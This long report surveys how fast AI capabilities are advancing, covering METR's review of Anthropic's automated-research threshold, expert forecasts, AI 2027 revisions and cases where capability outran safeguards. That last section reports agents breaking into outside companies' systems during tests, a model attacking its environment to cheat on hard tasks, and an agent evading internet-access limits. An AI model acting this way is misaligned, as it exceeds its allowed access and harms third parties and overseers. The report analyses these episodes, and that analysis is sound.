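As a result, readers can see that the benchmark scores have risen faster, but they cannot test the internal models that strengthen the trend. They also cannot reconstruct the 80 per cent estimate or the conclusion about bottlenecks. Even the missing evidence would not have settled these questions, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

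METR disclosed facts that bear on how far to trust that judgement. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the removals. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and improving its models' abilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

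Naam calls the removals irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and cites OpenAI's more detailed publications as the standard. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

### Anthropic's changing answer

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its August 2026 public risk report, the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, but "not yet" a doubling.

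The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR thought that calling the result roughly 2 would have told readers more than calling it less than 2.

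A gap of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, yet it separates "not yet" from "yes". METR said the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

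Anthropic changed its position in November, shortly before it sold shares to the public. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company first said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic filed a second amendment declaring that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than its observations of current models.

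Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But a decision based on expected models is partly a forecast, so it does not independently confirm METR's measurement. It shows that Anthropic no longer treats a doubling as a distant possibility.

METR's figures do not settle whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling, its own contribution was slightly less than a doubling. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, nevertheless took the assessment and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had crossed the threshold. McCandlish said that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where it stood against the policy.

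### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI released monthly data from January to July on how often AI completed real research tasks of various lengths inside the company. Google published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI extended its series in November.

Naam's 80 per cent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google come from these data. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's.

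Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. Its figures describe generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten still leaves a gap of three to four times. Real work also has the unclear aims and unwritten standards that benchmarks leave out.

If the gap is constant, it would only delay the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent task length rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. If he is right, progress on benchmarks is a poor guide even to the speed of progress in real research.

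Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they probably hand over harder ones as models improve. The real-world success rate for tasks of a given length might therefore rise slowly, or stay nearly flat, even when models are improving quickly. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but loses the realism that makes the companies' data valuable.

These results and METR's assessment of Anthropic can both be right, because AI can save researchers time without working reliably on long tasks. Suppose success falls with task length as in METR's formula, with a β of 1 and 80 per cent success on 16-minute tasks. AI then completes about 21 per cent of four-hour tasks. If a researcher delegates 100 of these and spends ten minutes checking each result, the successes save 84 hours and checking takes about 17. The work takes 333 hours instead of 400, a speed-up of 1.2 times. The speed-up is larger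 for shorter tasks.

In METR's interviews, staff also said that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against AI soon taking over research than against AI speeding up human researchers. Because the figures come from other companies, they also cannot show directly what happened at Anthropic.

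### How much research AI leads

Anthropic measures the move from assistance to autonomy with its own R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolates from the company's automation data and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly to come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

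The rise is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and it is hard to tell from the share of tasks AI leads how much faster the work is getting done. If a company counts every task equally and adds 35 small tasks led by AI to 100 led by people, AI leads 26 per cent of the total, even though people still lead all the tasks they led before. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to hand over, so a trend fitted to the first 25 per cent of tasks could be a bad guide to how quickly AI will take on the rest.

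Kirgis and colleagues (2026) examined the harder part in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering in two case studies, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and Anthropic's later internal models may do better. But the results agree with METR's finding that models do far worse at designing tests than at tasks a computer can mark.

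At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers there described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly wrote in a 30 November essay, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future".

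## What experts and forecasters expect

Few people can examine an AI company's unreleased models, so most public estimates of when machines will reach human level come from surveys, forecasting platforms and published forecasts. Recent estimates range from 2027 to 2098. Much of that spread comes from differences in who was asked and how "human level" was defined.

### Early polls

At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41 per cent of 123 participants said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports these figures and a larger survey from 2012 and 2013, in which respondents estimated when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of 549 people invited,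 170 replied. Their median estimates were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent.

The 2040 date depends on who took part. Three of the four groups surveyed had median dates between 2048 and 2050. The fourth, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, had a median of 2040 and supplied 72 of the 170 replies.

Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Their own survey's result was 27 years ahead. Later surveys have not followed this pattern.

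### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts, the group that counted jumps in technology, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The survey asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's standard, which covered only most professions and ignored cost. The survey also asks when people could build machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which the researchers as a group gave each outcome a 50 per cent chance.

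| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first survey, in 2016, gave 2061 as the date for tasks. Over the next eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey.

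The difference between the answers to the two questions is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Instead it is 56 years later. The surveyors do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the wording may contribute. A question about occupations may make people picture a surgeon or a judge and the hardest parts of the job, while "every task" is abstract. The gap is about three times as large as the change in the forecast date from what researchers learned between 2016 and 2024.

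The sample also has gaps. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate Claude 3.7 Sonnet and were almost two years old when the survey came out in September 2026.

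People at AI companies expect faster progress than others do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91 per cent of the staff and 39 per cent of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. Anthropic's staff know more about the newest systems, but people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join such a company, and its staff profit if it succeeds.

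### The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, and also superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports its survey from April and May 2026, which defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much as human labour and still qualify.

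The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that such an agreement comes before 2100, so it leaves out the 20 per cent chance that none does. Multiplying the probabilities gives an overall chance of about 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers.

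Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, gives much earlier dates. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* reported in early 2026 that Metaculus users put the chance of AGI at 25 per cent by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033. Here too, the date depends on the definition. In July, Metaculus's question list showed October 2032 for the first general AI system but August 2028 for a "weakly general" one.

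| Source | When asked | Who answered | What machines must do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | Four groups of experts | Most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Published AI researchers | Every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Published AI researchers | Every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
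| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Published AI researchers | Every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Beat strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Users of the site | Meet its criteria for a general AI system | 2032 |

In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers using a looser definition of AGI, as systems that perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, while 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but it suggests that experts may keep disagreeing for years after some of them think machines have reached human level.

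### A clear path or a "quantum leap"

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits.

Seventeen participants described a similar sequence, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about whether the last stage follows from the first two. Some saw a fairly clear, continuous path to automated AI research. Others expected large obstacles, which one participant said would take a "quantum leap" to overcome. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while those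 at universities were more divided and more often expected to need new ideas.

The main disagreement was over whether AI can learn to choose good research ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having them to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, so there is little to train a model on. Two others said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk. By contrast, a professor described much of AI research as a huge search through possible settings and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

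The two camps also work under different pressures. Participants at the companies said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, and one said that seeing past objections fail had made rapid progress more believable. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being taken for a crackpot. Sceptics replied that companies need to impress investors.

The split between companies and universities is based on a small number of participants. Field and colleagues did not choose them at random, and found ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They also used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. The study is more reliable on what the arguments are than on how many researchers accept each one.

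AI has since reached some of the milestones participants named, at least according to reported measurements. Several named time horizons of about 40 hours, which GPT-6 Astra reached a year later. Another suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, and Anthropic's staff now report a larger gain. Neither result settles the dispute, because there are doubts about both measurements.

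### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of an early and steep rise in AI capabilities is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes AI agents that improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially, and they pass human level around the middle of the year. They reach superintelligence by early 2028.

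AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* recalls that the group described this as one plausible course and said it could not "confidently predict a specific year". FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, disagreed even then. It expected these developments "much later" because real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years.

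The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later, using three milestones. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The last milestone is AI that beats top experts at virtually everything and can automate all white-collar work.

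| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI passes human level | Mid-2027, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031, in the group's new model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, Daniel Kokotajlo's median |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Before 2029, at 50 per cent (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, all the authors |

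The December model put superintelligence in July 2034. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the delay to physical limits included in the new model, such as shortages of power and chips. Kokotajlo's own median for the automated coder was late 2029, earlier than the model's. He moved it to mid-2028 in April, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Time horizons were doubling faster than he had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut the 80 per cent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

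That threefold change in the required horizon shows how much the method depends on judgement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that the approach has "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

### The update of 10 November 2026

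In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revise their forecast again because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. METR measured a rate of 1.9, which gives about this figure if AI caused 80 per cent of the increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive.

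All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
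| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's earlier model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The two dates for ECI points depend on whether one trusts the staff's reports or assumes that automation had no meaningful effect a year earlier. The date from Davidson's model applies only if better software alone can sustain an explosion, which is the disputed condition in the economic models.

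The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from one company, Anthropic. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if its index overstates the recent acceleration, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The last row raises a further problem. The group started with many simulated futures and kept the few that matched the new estimate. This is sound if the model is right and the actual future was one of its less likely ones. But such a surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining simulations may be wrong about what comes next. The result also depends on taking 1.7 as correct, when the low end of METR's range implies a speed-up from AI of only about 1.24. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because this implied that the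 speed-up had grown less steeply than in most of the simulations it had kept.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They call their analysis of why the old model failed highly preliminary. They also note that staff reports may be too optimistic, while most of the simple extrapolations omit further acceleration from automation.

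Outside the group, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the move towards earlier dates correct but too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He also thinks much of the evidence had been public for months. Naam objects that forecasts of this kind greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

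The forecast is also hard to grade because it applies only if there is no deliberate slowdown. The forecasters want an industry-wide pause, and if one happens, the forecast will not have been tested.

### How past forecasts have fared

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that a February 2026 self-assessment of the *AI 2027* scenario put progress at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. Results varied widely between measures. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the help AI gave to researchers was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the overall grade. One reply was that AI companies' revenue, then at 80 per cent of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

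The whole scenario depends on AI's effect on research, which is also the hardest quantity to grade. By November the group considered this effect five months ahead of the scenario. The change from far behind to clearly ahead within nine months may reflect real acceleration, but part of it may come from a change in the evidence, from the group's own estimates to METR's study of one company.

Other forecasters have been too cautious more often than too bold. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with events over 18 months. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to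 have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

Todd says he erred because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

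The panel made a similar mistake about time horizons. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best 80 per cent horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, but not to reach 8 hours until 2030. That implies a doubling time of more than two years, although horizons had been doubling about every four months. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. If GPT-6 Astra's 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, as in METR's early work, the 80 per cent horizon reached about 8 hours in September 2026.

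The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet confirmed the solution.

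Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through the newsletter and social-media posts of a group called the AI Digest.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
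| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Half of these people expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their short-term forecasts were no better than those of participants who expected it later. A good record of predicting next year's benchmarks is therefore little help in choosing between forecasters who expect human-level machines by 2030 and those who expect them decades later. Forecasters who agree about the scores may still disagree about what they mean for real work.

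Older models could also get most inputs right and still give poor dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model used the brain as a guide to how much computation human-level AI would need, as Moravec had, and estimated when companies could afford enough to train it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she predicted spending and hardware prices well but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second.

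### What surveys show about the shape of the curve

A median date does not show what path a forecaster expects. Someone who answers 2042 may expect steady growth until then, or little change for fifteen years followed by a sudden breakthrough. A wide range of dates does not mean that progress will be gradual either, because the range measures uncertainty about timing.

Repeated underestimates do not prove that progress is accelerating, because steady exponential growth will keep surprising people who expect it to slow down, as Todd did in early 2025. The AI Futures model's underestimate is more informative, because the model already allowed for acceleration and still gave too low a probability to the amount METR reported. But this evidence depends on METR's estimate for one company.

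Questions about the time between two milestones are a better measure of how fast experts expect progress to be. Müller and Bostrom asked experts how soon machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions after reaching human level. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5 and 50 per cent. Most experts at the time therefore expected the transition to take years or decades. Forecasters at AI Futures now consider it about as likely as not that AI will go from falling short of the best human researchers to automating all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

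According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Such progress would not have to involve a discontinuity. Christiano had argued that progress should usually be gradual, but his idea of gradual progress had always allowed for very fast growth.

Few surveys have asked about acceleration directly. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked people to predict future acceleration and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions. The survey had only 18 participants (eight experts and ten superforecasters).

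## Cases in which capability outran safeguards

Safety tests, protective measures and laws take time to prepare. If AI progresses quickly or jumps suddenly, systems may gain a dangerous ability before anyone is ready for it. Three episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of how much warning the companies had.

### How much warning a curve gives

Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, and developers start when the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, which is close to the recent pace, the best model will have a horizon of about 45 hours when they finish. If it doubles every two months, the horizon will be 128 hours.

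A company can try to start early by setting an alarm below the dangerous level. In the table, the alarm goes off at a quarter of that level.

| Course of progress | Growth in six months | Notice from the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Doubling every two months | 8-fold | 4 months |
| Doubling every four months, plus one fourfold jump | 11-fold | 8 months at most, possibly none |

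At the slower pace the safeguard is ready two months early, and at the faster pace it is two months late. To get six months' notice at the faster pace, the company would have to set the alarm at an eighth of the dangerous level. If progress then turned out slower, the alarm would go off a year before that level was reached, and people might stop taking it seriously. A jump can remove the notice, but progress is smooth in both of the first two rows, and the faster pace alone is enough to make the safeguard late. Christiano's expectation of fast but smooth progress is therefore only partly reassuring.

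Rodriguez points out that when AI helps to build AI, the sooner each model arrives, the less time there is to verify that it is safe before it starts helping to build the next one. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI warned in its first safety framework in 2023 that a "concentrated burst of capability gains" could outstrip people's ability to react.

Testers already struggle to keep up with new models. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at between 8.5 and 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers almost eleven months of progress. A company with a warning threshold of 20 or 40 hours could not have told from this result whether the model had already crossed it.

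The information governments rely on also goes out of date quickly. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they updated the International AI Safety Report less than a year after it was first published in January 2025. Legislation is even slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

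### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels for dangerous abilities. In computer security, a High model can find a working way into well-defended systems or give meaningful help with a complex intrusion. A Critical model can break into many hardened systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company first treated a model as High in February 2026 and rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September.

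OpenAI had years to prepare for the possibility of Critical cyber capabilities but only days of notice that it was imminent. It published the framework in December 2023. Before any model reached High, the company was planning as though each new one might. Its July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was still at High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had run the decisive tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before.

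OpenAI also said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. People were therefore working with the model before all its safeguards were in place.

By OpenAI's account, the safeguards caught up before release. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 per cent. The share that got through fell almost fivefold between two models released about two months apart, so protection can improve quickly as well. But OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced security abilities and warned that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

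Seven months is a poor measure of speed, because nobody knows how far apart the two levels are and OpenAI assigns the ratings itself. If OpenAI was being cautious when it treated the February model as High, the models may have gone from one level to the next in less than seven months. Astra scored 100 per cent on one existing test, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data. It built a new test from 20 more recent security flaws, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement seems real, though its size is uncertain.

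Governments can sometimes gain time by delaying a release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that its abilities could be assessed. Such a delay protects the public from misuse but does not stop the developer from using the model internally.

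### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic intends its threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress, as an early warning. By the time AI reaches it, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. METR thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

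These two judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger does. The concern is how long the warning took to recognise. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, almost four months after the date of the models METR considered. If those models had already crossed it, the time horizon doubled about once during the delay. In the example above, a delay of that length would have used up half of the eight months' notice.

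Careful checking causes some of such a delay. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and at the latest doubling time the time horizon grows by about 60 per cent in that period. A faster review is likely to be shallower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined whether Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions. They relied solely on the company's own report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

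Earlier in the year, METR had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR later measured at the company. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because later tests suggested that the model could not do the research, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

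Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains an updated threshold for automated research. It also lists, as a limitation of its analysis, that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic thus accepts that its models' abilities might change sharply in a way its earlier tests did not reveal.

A threshold can also fail when progress is gradual, because if every step is small, there may never be an obvious moment to raise the alarm. Mowshowitz observes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that each new model is moderately more capable than the last, and that Anthropic then decides whether the increase is enough to count. He complains that, for biological risks, outsiders do not know what result would have been enough. He thinks most of the company's decisions are good, but strongly disputes its finding that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold for automated research.

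### Pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a computer-security test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have been enough to prevent the incident. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's internal monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools.

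Extending the protections still took weeks, because OpenAI had to decide for each kind of work whether that work could safely resume. The new monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company in a close race therefore has a reason to put off such measures until something goes wrong.

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, in which models faced very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs. Astra never did, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet.

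The next version did not repeat the good result. In September OpenAI announced another pause in training after an agent evaded limits on its internet access during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

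The warning about GPT-6.1 Astra came from tests before release, rather than from actual harm to another company, as in July. That is an improvement, and it suggests that a company can stop itself in time if its tests are good enough. The pauses were also short compared with the doubling times. At the recent pace, the time horizon grows by only about 8 per cent in two weeks.

### What the cases cannot show

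In all three cases, capability outran safeguards without a sudden jump. Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was close to the existing trend, and METR measured a faster rate of progress at Anthropic, not a jump. The cases show that safeguards can fall behind even when progress is smooth, but they are not evidence about how likely a sudden jump is.

These three episodes at two companies cannot show how often safeguards fall behind. They are also a selected sample, because companies and journalists have more reason to publicise a break-in or a crossed threshold than a safeguard that was ready in time. Failures that nobody noticed, or that a company did not disclose, are missing as well.

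Speed may not have been the cause, either. Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests at Anthropic, and the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later backed away from that letter, according to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that alarming reports about AI agents soon attract rebuttals that blame poor programming or bad security practice.

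A badly isolated test is an ordinary engineering mistake that people could make at any pace of progress, but it can now do more damage, because a strong model may reach another company's computers where a weak one would probably never find the way out. Even the Breakthrough Journal writers, who doubt that agents act of their own volition, accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

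### Whether to slow down

One way to give safeguards more time is to slow the progress of AI. On 12 September 2026 Amodei urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading developers, KSL reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a voluntary global slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Tom Davidson had argued in 2025 that going slowly matters most during the period when the most extreme risks emerge.

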